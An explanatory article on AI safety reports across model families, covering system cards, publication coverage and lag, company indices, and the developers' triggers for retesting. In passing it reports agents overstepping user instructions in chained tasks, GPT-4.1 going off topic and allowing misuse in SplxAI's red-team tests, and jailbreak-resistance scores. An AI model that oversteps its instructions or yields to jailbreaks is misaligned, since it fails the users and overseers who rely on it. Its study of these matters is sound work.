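# Safety Reports Across AI Model Families: When They Appear and What They Cover

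## What safety reports are and how AI models come in families

A safety report is an AI developer's account of a model's risks, the tests run on it and the safeguards added to it. Developers usually publish one with a flagship, the most capable model of its generation. They also sell smaller, cheaper and updated versions under the same name, which form a family with the flagship. The public often learns much less about these other versions than about the flagship.

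GPT-6, from ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, is a recent example. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released the flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a long report on the model's training, its resistance to misuse, its conduct when it works unsupervised, and its ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. On 22 September, OpenAI added an appendix on the smaller GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The appendix gives their scores and mostly refers readers to the Astra text for the methods. OpenAI ran fewer tests on Luna. It skipped the biology tests for OpenAI's highest danger level because Luna had scored below an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the tests for the level below.

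### Model cards, system cards and framework reports

The model card is the oldest of these documents. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), most of whom worked at Google at the time, proposed it in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* and presented it at a conference in January 2019. They were concerned about bias. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face-recognition systems failed to detect her face, and she and a collaborator later showed that such systems made more errors on darker-skinned women. Buyers could not have learned this from any documentation that came with the systems.

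So Mitchell and colleagues asked developers to attach a record of one or two pages to each model they released. It has nine sections:

- model details, such as the developer, date and version
- intended use
- factors that might change performance, such as a person's age or skin type
- metrics
- evaluation data
- training data
- quantitative results
- ethical considerations
- caveats and recommendations

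The paper asks developers to report results by group and by combinations of groups, since a good average can hide a serious failure for one group. It works through two examples, a detector of smiling faces and a detector of toxic comments. It also asks developers to state how each version differs from earlier ones, which becomes difficult with model families. Companies could withhold proprietary training techniques.

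Mitchell and colleagues intended model cards for engineers choosing between models, policymakers, and people affected by a model's decisions, who might use the card to seek a remedy. They also expected developers to benefit, because buyers can compare documented models. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of 32,000 model cards, provides some evidence of this benefit. It found that the cards had a moderate effect on how often people download a model.

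Unlike a smile detector, which does one job, a general-purpose language model does thousands, some of them harmful, and the tests for these do not fit in two pages. Developers have therefore expanded the format. The *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) from Google DeepMind, Google's AI division, describes the purpose of the company's model cards as giving essential information on limitations, mitigations and safety performance, and notes that the company may revise the cards as models change.

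A system card usually covers safety tests at more length. The word "system" fits because users interact with a product that includes filters, monitors and account checks as well as the model. OpenAI ran many of the Astra tests with those layers off, to see how the model itself would behave, and others with them on. The setting matters too. When OpenAI put Astra inside "dots", its always-on agents, it added another appendix with new tests. In one of them, the agent worked through a chain of related tasks, and OpenAI counted moderate cases of overstepping the user's instructions. It flagged 8.6% of samples when there were five tasks between the first and the last, and 19.7% when there were ten.

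The published card is partly a summary. OpenAI keeps a fuller internal report on safeguards, including details that could help an attacker, and its Safety Advisory Group uses that report when it advises the company's leaders on a launch. The published card is for customers, outside researchers, journalists and officials. OpenAI can also revise it after publication. Nineteen days after publishing Astra's card, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on a set of health questions and recorded the correction in a change log.

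A safety-framework report is narrower in scope. Several developers have a safety framework, a published set of rules for testing severe risks and for what to do when a model reaches a set level, called a capability threshold. A framework may also set a lower alert threshold to warn that the capability threshold could be near. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the automation of AI research. It also includes an exploratory look at misalignment, the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions.

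In the cyber section, for example, Google DeepMind selected more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the past fifteen years and asked experts how much each phase had cost the attackers and how much of it AI could foreseeably automate. It then ran dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help cause severe harm. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in an older set but completed none of the 13 in a newer set from start to finish. These results reached the alert threshold, but Google DeepMind judged that the model had not reached the capability threshold and released it with mitigations in place.

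Google DeepMind's safety pages explain that full results go into these reports and a summary goes into the model cards. The company also publishes technical reports, which its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) likens to academic papers.

These names are used loosely. The journalists Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, treat "system card" and "model card" as two names for the same thing. A document's title is a poor guide to how much testing was done for it.

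### How a family arises

Families exist mostly because large models are expensive to run and many tasks do not need one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes together the three members of the company's previous generation: Sol, the flagship; Terra, a capable lower-cost model; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. Cheaper models can still perform well. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) calls Terra competitive with the earlier GPT-5.5 at half the price. Google released Gemini 3 Flash a month after Gemini 3 Pro, and 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 3 Flash with Pro-level performance, rolling out now* (2025) reports that it was comparable to the larger model and ahead of it on some tests.

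There are several ways to make a sibling, and they differ in how much of the original survives.

The smaller model in a family is most independent of the flagship when developers train it separately. It has fewer weights, the numbers set during training, and may be trained on much the same data. Developers follow the same recipe as for the flagship but don't reuse any of its weights.

Distillation ties the two more closely. The developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher". The student can imitate the teacher's text, or it can learn to match the probabilities the teacher gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). If the teacher gives a token probability p and the student gives it q, training reduces the sum of p × log(p/q) over all tokens, which is zero only when the two models' probabilities match exactly. They never quite match, and the student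 may copy some behaviors better than others. For example, it may learn what the teacher knows about chemistry without learning when the teacher refuses to discuss it.

Quantisation stores an existing model's weights at lower precision. Developers often store each weight in 16 bits. To reduce this to 4 bits, they round the weight to the nearest of 16 evenly spaced values, each a whole number times a scale shared by a block of weights. Within the range of those values, the rounding error is at most half the gap between neighbouring values. A model with 100 billion weights shrinks from 200 gigabytes to about 50. Rounding changes the weights slightly, and only testing can show whether it also changes the model's behaviour.

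Developers also release point updates, in which they train a released model further and ship the result under the same or nearly the same name. In August 2026 OpenAI put a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT while its coding tool, Codex, kept the old one, so it had to distinguish the "July" and "August" models in *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for that update. For GPT-5.1, an earlier update to GPT-5, OpenAI wrote an addendum with new scores on its baseline safety tests and described the safeguards as largely the same as in the GPT-5 card.

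A new reasoning mode can change a safety verdict even if it changes the model's weights little or not at all. It lets the model write out more intermediate steps, or follow several lines of thought at once, before it answers. Google DeepMind reported that Deep Think, a version of Gemini 2.5 that reasons for longer, was the first Gemini model to reach the alert threshold for weapons of mass destruction. At first the company could not rule out that Deep Think had also reached the capability threshold, but further analysis convinced it that the model had not.

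Finally, developers make specialised versions by training a model further for one field or relaxing its refusals for vetted users. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* index of safety documents lists a system card for GPT-6 Cyber but only an addendum for GPT-Rosalind-6. GPT-6.1 Terra, a new member of the main family, is covered by an addendum to the Astra card.

Developers can combine these methods, and outsiders often cannot tell which ones they used. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) describes one small model as "built off of" Gemini 3 Pro, and its *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Model Card* describes another as "based on" Gemini 3 Pro. Both phrases could describe distillation or several other methods.

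### From internal use to released weights

A model meets the world in stages, and a safety report can arrive at any of them.

A developer's own staff use a new model first, often to write code, while the public may not know it exists. If the model is capable enough, this internal use carries its own risks. OpenAI's safety framework required safeguards for Astra before anyone outside the company had access, because of the model's hacking ability. OpenAI encrypted the stored copies of the model, monitored its work with a system that could page a human to stop it, and required it to pass alignment tests before employees could use it. The public learned of these measures on the day the model was released.

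Next, the developer may release a preview. Some previews are small. OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 on 26 June 2026 and published a system card for that stage about two weeks before the card for the wider launch. In other cases, "preview" or "experimental" is a label on a model that the public can already use, as with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in the spring of 2025. In a later card, Google DeepMind changed the March version's label from "Preview" to "Experimental (03-25)" and gave the "Preview" label to a version from May. The choice of starting date affects the measured publication lag, which is the number of days between the public's first access to a model and its safety report. A developer that counts from general release, when the model becomes a standard product, will get a much smaller number than a critic who counts from the preview.

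Until the weights are released, the model runs on computers that the developer or its partners control, so the developer can add a filter, watch for abuse or withdraw the model. Once the weights are released, the developer loses that control. Anyone can download the model, remove its safeguards with further training, quantise it or distil it, and nobody can recall the copies. The people who add these new versions to the family have not promised to report on them.

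### What developers promised in 2023 and 2024

The leading developers made commitments, first at the White House and then at an international summit in Seoul. AGORA's archived copy of *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* lists the seven companies that signed in July 2023. Eight more signed in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the companies that signed in Seoul, and MLex (2025), a news service on regulation, reported four later additions.

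| Commitments | Who signed | Models covered |
|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Those more powerful than the industry frontier |
| White House, September 2023 | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability | Those more powerful than the company's own best model |
| Seoul, May 2024 | All seven companies from July 2023; Cohere and IBM from September 2023; and G42, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Zhipu.ai; in February 2025 also Nvidia, Magic AI, MiniMax, 01.ai | Those that match or exceed the most advanced models |

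Both White House texts contain the same reporting promise. In *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies commit to publish reports "for all new significant model public releases within scope", but the text sets no deadline. Each report should include the safety evaluations, the limitations that bear on proper use, the effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing, which is a decent outline of a system card.

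For model families, the weak point is the phrase "within scope". The July text covers models more powerful than the "current industry frontier" and gives GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of that frontier. If "current" means July 2023, even cheap models from 2026 are well above the threshold, and each significant release needs a report. If the frontier moves as models improve, only models that surpass all earlier ones need reports, and nearly all smaller models in a family are exempt. The September wording, in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), compares a model with the company's own best. If that threshold also moves, a company that releases its flagship first doesn't have to report on the weaker models that follow.

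The Seoul signatories agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in France in February 2025, and to "provide public transparency on the implementation" of it, except for information that would increase risk or expose commercial secrets. They also reaffirmed that they would publicly report capabilities and limitations. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), does not require a separate report for each model. Its definition of frontier AI includes models that match the most advanced ones, so a small model as capable as its family's flagship is arguably covered.

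Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and called it its most capable model yet, so these promises covered it on almost any reading. On 9 April Nolan and Kahn reported that it still had no model card, in apparent violation of the White House and Seoul commitments and of a similar code that the G7 countries had drawn up in October 2023. A Google spokesperson replied that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Nolan and Kahn that if developers kept falling short, lawmakers would have to write transparency rules that companies could not avoid. The White House signatories had meant their promises to last only until regulation on the same issues took effect, and California and the European Union have since passed laws that cover some of those issues.

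## How many releases have a safety report, and how soon

To find out whether developers keep promises like these, someone has to count releases and reports. The result depends heavily on what they count.

Coverage is the share of a developer's releases that have a safety report specific to the model. Publication lag is the time between the public's first access to a model and the publication of its report. Completeness is the share of items on a checklist that a report covers. For example, the White House commitments provide a four-item checklist, so a report that omits one item, such as adversarial testing, scores 75%.

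A developer can do well on some measures and badly on others, for example by publishing a punctual and thorough report on only one model in ten. Lag is the easiest measure to misread because it can be calculated only for releases that have a report. If a developer reports on time for its flagship and never reports on the next fifty models, its average lag is zero. The share of all releases that had a report within a given number of days is a safer measure because it also counts the models without reports.

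Anyone scoring a report for completeness has to decide whether to count material that it leaves to another document. OpenAI's appendix on GPT-6 Sol and Luna leaves most of the methods to the Astra text, so a scorer could mark them as missing or present, depending on how strict the scorer is. A completeness score means little unless the scorer states the rule used.

### 857 Chinese releases

In October 2026 SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, published a count that can be used to calculate all three measures. The firm reviewed 857 models that Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun, Tencent and Z.ai released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) gives the main figures. Antipov (2026), in *Дешевле, злее и без соплей*, an article for the Russian news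 site SecurityLab, adds the timing of the safety reports and some of their contents.

| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| A published safety result matched to the model | 31 | 3.6% |
| A matched result at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| A matched result known to have come after launch | 16 | 1.9% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |

SemiAnalysis counted only specific published results on harmful answers, evasion of safeguards, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities that it could tie to a particular version of a model. A general statement about safety would not qualify. This may explain why the 31 matched releases and the 813 with no disclosure add up to 844, which is 13 short of the total. Those 13 presumably came with some safety information that did not meet these conditions.

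Coverage, then, is 3.6%. For the 16 late results the median lag was 42 days and the longest was 349. Half of the late results had appeared by the median, so about 17 of the 857 releases (2.0%) had a result within 42 days. Within 349 days the figure was at least 25 releases (2.9%). Antipov gives no timing for the remaining six matched results, but even with all of them the share stops at 3.6%. Someone who saw only the median would conclude that Chinese developers publish about six weeks late, when for a typical release they have published nothing. (The newest models had only days or weeks to acquire a report before the count closed, which makes the picture slightly too bleak.)

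Few of the nine documents ready at launch were complete. Four described how the model behaves on safety tests, and three included tests of its ability to help with cyberattacks or biological harm. The document for Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came closest to a real assessment of that kind. So about one launch in 286 came with the kind of test that safety frameworks depend on.

These figures cover only what developers publish, and both accounts of the count point out that a developer may test a model thoroughly without publishing anything. The count also leaves out some requirements of Chinese law. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), expert reviewers credited Chinese companies with a stronger baseline of accountability in some areas because they must label AI-generated content and report incidents. But according to Antipov, China does not require developers of advanced models to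 test for dangerous capabilities, so the law gives no reason to assume that they run such tests privately.

The denominator is a bigger problem, because many of the 857 releases are small variants. Suppose a developer offers a model in eight sizes, each in a raw version and a version tuned for conversation, and publishes a report only on the largest conversational one. Coverage is 1 in 16, or 6%, if each version counts as a release, and 100% if the family counts once. The lower figure is relevant to someone who runs the smallest version on a laptop and wants to know whether anyone tested it, while the higher figure suits someone who wants to know whether the developer examined its most capable model. SemiAnalysis counts each version separately, so its figure isn't evidence that Chinese developers ignore 95% of their important models.

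Variants probably do not explain most of the gap, though. SemiAnalysis found no published results for 93% of reasoning models, compared with 94.9% of all models. Reasoning models are generally more capable, so if developers were mainly skipping minor versions, the figure for reasoning models should be much lower than the overall one. The comparison is rough, since reasoning models come in small sizes too.

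A missing report usually doesn't mean a developer broke a promise, either. The count begins two years before the White House commitments, and of these nine developers only Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and MiniMax signed the Seoul commitments. An average over almost six years could also hide a recent improvement.

### What exists for American developers

The nearest American equivalent is a collection of documents rather than a count. In *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) gathered 22 model and system cards with their supporting pages, about 476,000 words in all, and tried to condense them to the size of trading cards. The resulting website, Free Systems' *Model Cards*, covers 28 models: nine from OpenAI, seven from Anthropic, three from Meta, two from Google DeepMind, one from xAI, and the rest from smaller American, European and Chinese developers.

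This selection can't be used to calculate the share of releases that have a safety report, because it leans towards flagships and doesn't list everything each developer released. For example, it includes GPT-5.6 Sol but not the cheaper Terra and Luna. It does show that safety reporting is uneven within the United States. Campsie and colleagues write that Grok 4.6, which xAI released in August 2026, was the first Grok model with an extensive card.

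Under SemiAnalysis's rule, some American families would score far above 3.6%. OpenAI published results for Astra, Sol and Luna in the GPT-6 family, and its GPT-5.6 card covers Sol, Terra and Luna, so the two families score six out of six. But both are recent and OpenAI publishes a lot, so we can't infer much from them about older models, specialised versions or other companies. A fair comparison with China would need every American release since 2021, including minor ones.

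### Two indices of companies

Two regularly published indices compare American developers with others. Both score companies mainly on their flagship models, so a company's score drops little or not at all if it doesn't document the other models in the family.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, giving a point for each indicator on which the company had disclosed enough. The indicators cover a model's training data and computing power, its properties and release, and its use and effects. The researchers asked companies to submit a report on their own practices. For six that did not, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, the researchers used AI agents to search public material and checked the results by hand.

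The average score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs together averaged 78. A middle group of Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36. Mistral, Midjourney and xAI averaged 15. The highest-scoring companies sell mainly to businesses, which may ask for documentation, while the companies with the most prominent models had middling scores. Companies that wrote their own reports also scored considerably higher, so the index partly measures how much effort companies put into participating.

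The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. Some of the fall in 2025 comes from changes in the assessment. Wan and colleagues rewrote many indicators and added companies that had never taken part, and in 2024 they had relied on reports that the companies submitted. A harder test can't explain all of the fall, because companies' scores moved very differently. Most companies scored in both years lost points, but Amazon lost only 2, Anthropic 5 and Google 6, while OpenAI lost 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. IBM's score rose. Some companies also stopped disclosing information they had shared before. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

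The index found that companies usually disclose that they evaluated a flagship model for risks, but often give too little detail for an outsider to repeat the tests. It also found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. Without that information, a reader cannot tell whether a model solved a problem or had already seen the answer.

The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, covers safety practices more broadly. Seven outside experts reviewed evidence on nine companies, gathered up to 3 June 2026 and organised under 37 indicators in six domains. Each expert graded the domains closest to their own field and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain and then averaged the domains, counting an A as 4.0 and an F as 0. The domains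 closest to release documents are Risk Assessment, which covers the tests that companies ran on their current flagship models, and Information Sharing.

| Company | Overall | Risk Assessment | Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | D |
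| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | D- |

None of the ten indicators in the Information Sharing domain covers whether each release has a safety report or how soon it appears. They include whether the company publishes its system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives its model), participates in voluntary codes, and endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The Risk Assessment domain is a better guide to what a flagship's report contains, and the three leaders tie at C+ in that domain. Its six indicators include evaluations of dangerous capabilities, trials of how much a model helps people cause harm, and testing by outsiders before release.

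The two indices differ enough that DeepSeek reached the middle group for transparency but received an F for risk assessment. A developer can be fairly open about how it built a model while publishing little about the model's dangers.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it must assume official reports are truthful, and that it has difficulty telling poor disclosure from poor practice. In the 2025 edition, reviewers said that even companies with better reports gave too little attention to key categories of risk, did not adequately test whether their results hold outside the test setting, and used external reviewers who were not truly independent.

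### Why page counts mislead

Critics often compare safety reports by length, because anyone can check it. In July 2026, the comparison was between 319 pages for Anthropic's Claude Fable, 77 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and 26 for Google's Gemini 3. Anthropic's report was about twelve times as long as Google's, which probably reflects some real difference in how much the companies disclose, but it is hard to say how large that difference is.

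Developers divide their material differently. OpenAI's 77 pages cover three models, and the total for a Gemini model depends on whether one adds the framework report to the model card. The contents also differ. Campsie and colleagues found that some cards consist largely of capability benchmarks, while others give more space to safety tests and deployment decisions. If two companies report the same benchmark but use different tools or settings, the extra pages do not help a reader compare the models.

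Long reports also take more time to read. The system cards in the collection average about 30,700 words, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's analyses of single releases are often as long as a book. A developer could double a report's length with tables and sample conversations and still omit a biology test that a reader needs. Counting how many checklist questions a report answers takes more work than measuring its length, but padding does not improve the score.

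### When Google published the Gemini 3.5 Flash card

Even claims about whether a report exists can be wrong. Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May 2026 at its annual developer conference. Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026), a newsletter issue written at the launch, said that Google had published no safety card and had not committed to a date for one. It also criticized Google for not disclosing its "Preparedness Framework" classifications, although that framework is OpenAI's. In July, commentators were still saying that the model had no card or comparable report.

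Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) is seven pages long and marked "Published: May 2026", with no day. It could have appeared anywhere from 1 May, 18 days before the model's release, to 31 May, 12 days after it. An archived copy shows that the card was online by 22 May. Google is unlikely to have posted it before announcing the model, so the lag was probably between zero and three days.

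Google does not seem to have written the card in response to complaints. A link in the file to the company's developer documentation has a tracking code timestamped 15 May, so somebody was probably working on the card four days before the launch.

Handy AI may therefore have been right when the newsletter went out, if the card appeared a day or two after the model. By July, the claim that no card existed was false. The claim that there was no *comparable* report is more defensible, because the card is short and bases most of its assessment of severe risks on tests of another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. But that criticism is about how complete the report is, and Google can easily dismiss it if critics present it as a complaint about whether or when Google published a report. The case also differs from Gemini 2.5 Pro a year earlier, when Google confirmed that the report was still to come.

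Developers also use different names for these reports, so a person who searches for a "system card" may not find Google's "model card". A launch-day article that says a report is missing may stay online unchanged after the developer publishes it. Researchers can avoid these errors by recording the day of first public access and the earliest archived copy of the report, and by giving the lag as a range when the exact day is unknown.

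SemiAnalysis had to make this kind of search 857 times, often for obscure models, so it will have missed some reports, and its 3.6% is best read as a minimum. But even if it missed as many matched results as it found, coverage would rise to only 7.2%.

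## How developers decide which models need their own report

Developers deliberately release some models without a report. When OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, it said the model had no system card because it was "not a frontier model". Before each release, a company's staff decide whether the model is new or a version of an old one, whether it is more capable than models they have already tested, whether people will use it in new ways, and whether the company's safety framework calls for fresh tests. Companies have written rules for these decisions, but the rules leave a lot to the judgement of the company that wants to release the model.

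### From a new model to a new test

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) treats two versions as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same "foundational training run", the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. By that definition, regardless of name, a point update or a longer-reasoning mode is still the original model, while a small model that Google trains from scratch is a new one. Distilled models are harder to classify because each has its own training run but gets much of its ability from a teacher model that had a different one.

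Developers then ask how capable the model is. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes a common method called a relative capability assessment, in which the developer compares a new model with models it has already evaluated. If the new model is weaker in every area, there is less reason to expect a new danger.

The result depends on which older model the developer uses for comparison. Suppose a company retests after a gain of ten points on some benchmark, and releases five updates, each four points better than the last. If it compares each update with the one before, it never retests, even though the fifth update is 20 points above the original. If it compares each update with the last fully tested version, it retests at the third. Google DeepMind's 2026 framework uses the last fully assessed version, so small gains can't add up unnoticed.

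A model can also need new tests even if its weights haven't changed. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers significant changes in how the company offers an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, releasing its weights or adding major features. Tests that relied on OpenAI's filters and monitoring would be of little use for a model that anyone can download.

### The written triggers

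METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists frameworks from twelve companies in its comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Five of the best-known developers use quite different kinds of rules to decide which models need their own report.

| Developer | Framework | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold, unless an existing report on safeguards covers the risk |
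| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, April 2026 | The first external release of a frontier model; later versions if they are materially more capable and this could undermine the case for accepting their risks |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.0, February 2026 | Risk Reports on its models; version 2.2 had required full tests of any model "notably more capable" than the last one fully tested |
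| xAI | Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | No release if the model lies more than 50% of the time on an honesty test called MASK |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, 2025 | Frontier models, judged by whether they would uniquely enable someone to cause a listed catastrophe |

Under OpenAI's rule, a smaller model can avoid new tests in two ways. If the flagship it came from was below the "High" capability threshold, a footnote ordinarily exempts models that OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or quantises from it from additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that capability has risen significantly. If the flagship reached High, OpenAI has already written a Safeguards Report for it, and a smaller model released with the same safeguards may pose no risk that the report doesn't address. So the rule mostly requires new tests for small models that are unexpectedly capable or that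 OpenAI releases with weaker safeguards.

Someone has to test a model to discover that it is unexpectedly strong. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet new laws in California and the European Union, partly addresses this problem. It provides for "lighter-touch" evaluations when OpenAI releases an updated model, to check whether the model needs more safeguards or its report needs an update, but OpenAI commits to running them only "from time to time".

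Google DeepMind screens models in more detail. After each round of post-training (the later training that shapes a model's behaviour and skills), staff look at the new version's origin, size, types of input and benchmark scores, and may run quick versions of the danger tests. If the new version has improved enough, Google considers a full assessment. Staff may also screen models that are not at the frontier.

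That second step has become more demanding. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), in force from September 2025, called for a further risk assessment if a later version had "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Under the April 2026 version, Google must also believe that the gain could materially undermine its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. A large improvement in translation, for example, might now need no further assessment. That seems sensible, but it also gives Google one more judgement to make in private. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, welcomes the clearer process but points out that Google has not said who can block a release or what happens when its teams disagree.

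Neither "meaningful" nor "material" is defined by a number. Anthropic's version 2.2, by contrast, counted a model as notably more capable after a fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) or after six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Outsiders can argue about a numerical threshold more easily than about an adjective, although a model just below the threshold may be no safer than one just above it.

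Anthropic has since loosened its policy. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher reports that version 3.0 dropped the company's core promise to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Gallagher is openly critical of the companies and draws on the work of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks broken commitments. The article also quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy at Anthropic. He wrote that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because a finding that a model had crossed a threshold could force a costly slowdown. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls as a result. Even so, a company has a strong reason to decide that a trigger has not been met if meeting it would delay a release.

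Disagreements can continue even after a model has clearly met a trigger. In February 2026 OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as High in cybersecurity. Its framework links that level to safeguards against misalignment, and critics accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that met the required standard. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had intended the requirement to apply only to models that can also act on their own for long periods. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous. When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides, and no outside body can overrule it before a launch.

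The rules may change again soon. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds.

A company could also follow its framework, test a small model thoroughly and publish nothing, because a rule that requires it to test a model does not necessarily require it to publish the results. OpenAI promises to release its results for "major deployments" but gives no criteria for what counts as major. Google DeepMind's section on disclosure is mostly about sharing information with governments, which the company aims to do if a model reaches a critical capability level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. The section contains no promise of a public report on each model.

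### GPT-4.1 and the frontier label

OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025, with the smaller GPT-4.1 mini and nano. According to VentureBeat, the full-sized model scored 21.4 percentage points higher than GPT-4o on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems. OpenAI presented it to businesses as an improvement on GPT-4o, which many of them were already using.

OpenAI had published safety reports for earlier fine-tuned models, so critics noticed that GPT-4.1 had none. Adler accepted that people could disagree about whether fine-tuned models need testing, but wanted OpenAI to be clearer that it had backed off an earlier commitment. CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing* describes an evaluation by SplxAI, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses. SplxAI set up a financial-advice chatbot with 11 security rules and ran more than 1,000 simulated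 test cases, using the same instructions it had used with GPT-4o. GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off topic and allow deliberate misuse.

Adding OpenAI's recommended wording to the old instructions did not fix the problem, and in some cases raised the error rate. Instructions written from scratch worked better, but SplxAI spent four to five hours on them. SplxAI, which sells security services, tested only one chatbot, and the original instructions suited the older model. But a business that switched from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 would probably have kept its old instructions, and nothing from OpenAI at launch would have warned it about the problem.

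An OpenAI spokesperson referred CyberScoop to the Preparedness Framework's rule about a "plausible chance" of reaching a capability threshold, and to a 2023 company post that limited OpenAI's commitments to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Those are the terms of the July 2023 White House commitments. OpenAI was relying on the looser reading, in which the frontier moves as new models are released. If the frontier had stayed fixed at GPT-4, the commitments would have covered GPT-4.1, which was more capable. The framework that OpenAI cited is dated 15 April, the day after GPT-4.1 launched.

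OpenAI's position was reasonable with regard to severe risks. In its framework, OpenAI judged that even its most advanced models could not yet pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. It offered GPT-4.1 as an alternative to its stronger reasoning models for simpler coding work, so it would have been surprising if GPT-4.1 had reached a threshold that those models had not. But SplxAI had found a more ordinary problem, which was that GPT-4.1 was harder to keep to its instructions. Customers who hear that a model is "not a frontier model" learn something about the chance of a catastrophe, but not whether the model will misbehave in a customer-service chat.

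The framework leaves out other harms. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. After that change, a new model could be far more persuasive than its predecessor without triggering the framework's tests.

OpenAI published safety results for GPT-4.1 a month after the launch. On 14 May it brought GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini into ChatGPT and opened its Safety Evaluations Hub, a website with scores for many of its models. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* state that both models had been through "standard safety evaluations", without saying when. eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand* (2025) and VentureBeat list some of the results for GPT-4.1, on a scale from 0 to 1:

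| Test | Score |
|---|---|
| Avoiding unsafe answers to standard harmful requests | 0.99 |
| Avoiding unsafe answers to harder requests | 0.86 |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | 0.96 |
| Resisting jailbreaks in StrongReject, an academic test | 0.23 |
| Following the developer's standing instructions when a user contradicts them | 0.71 |

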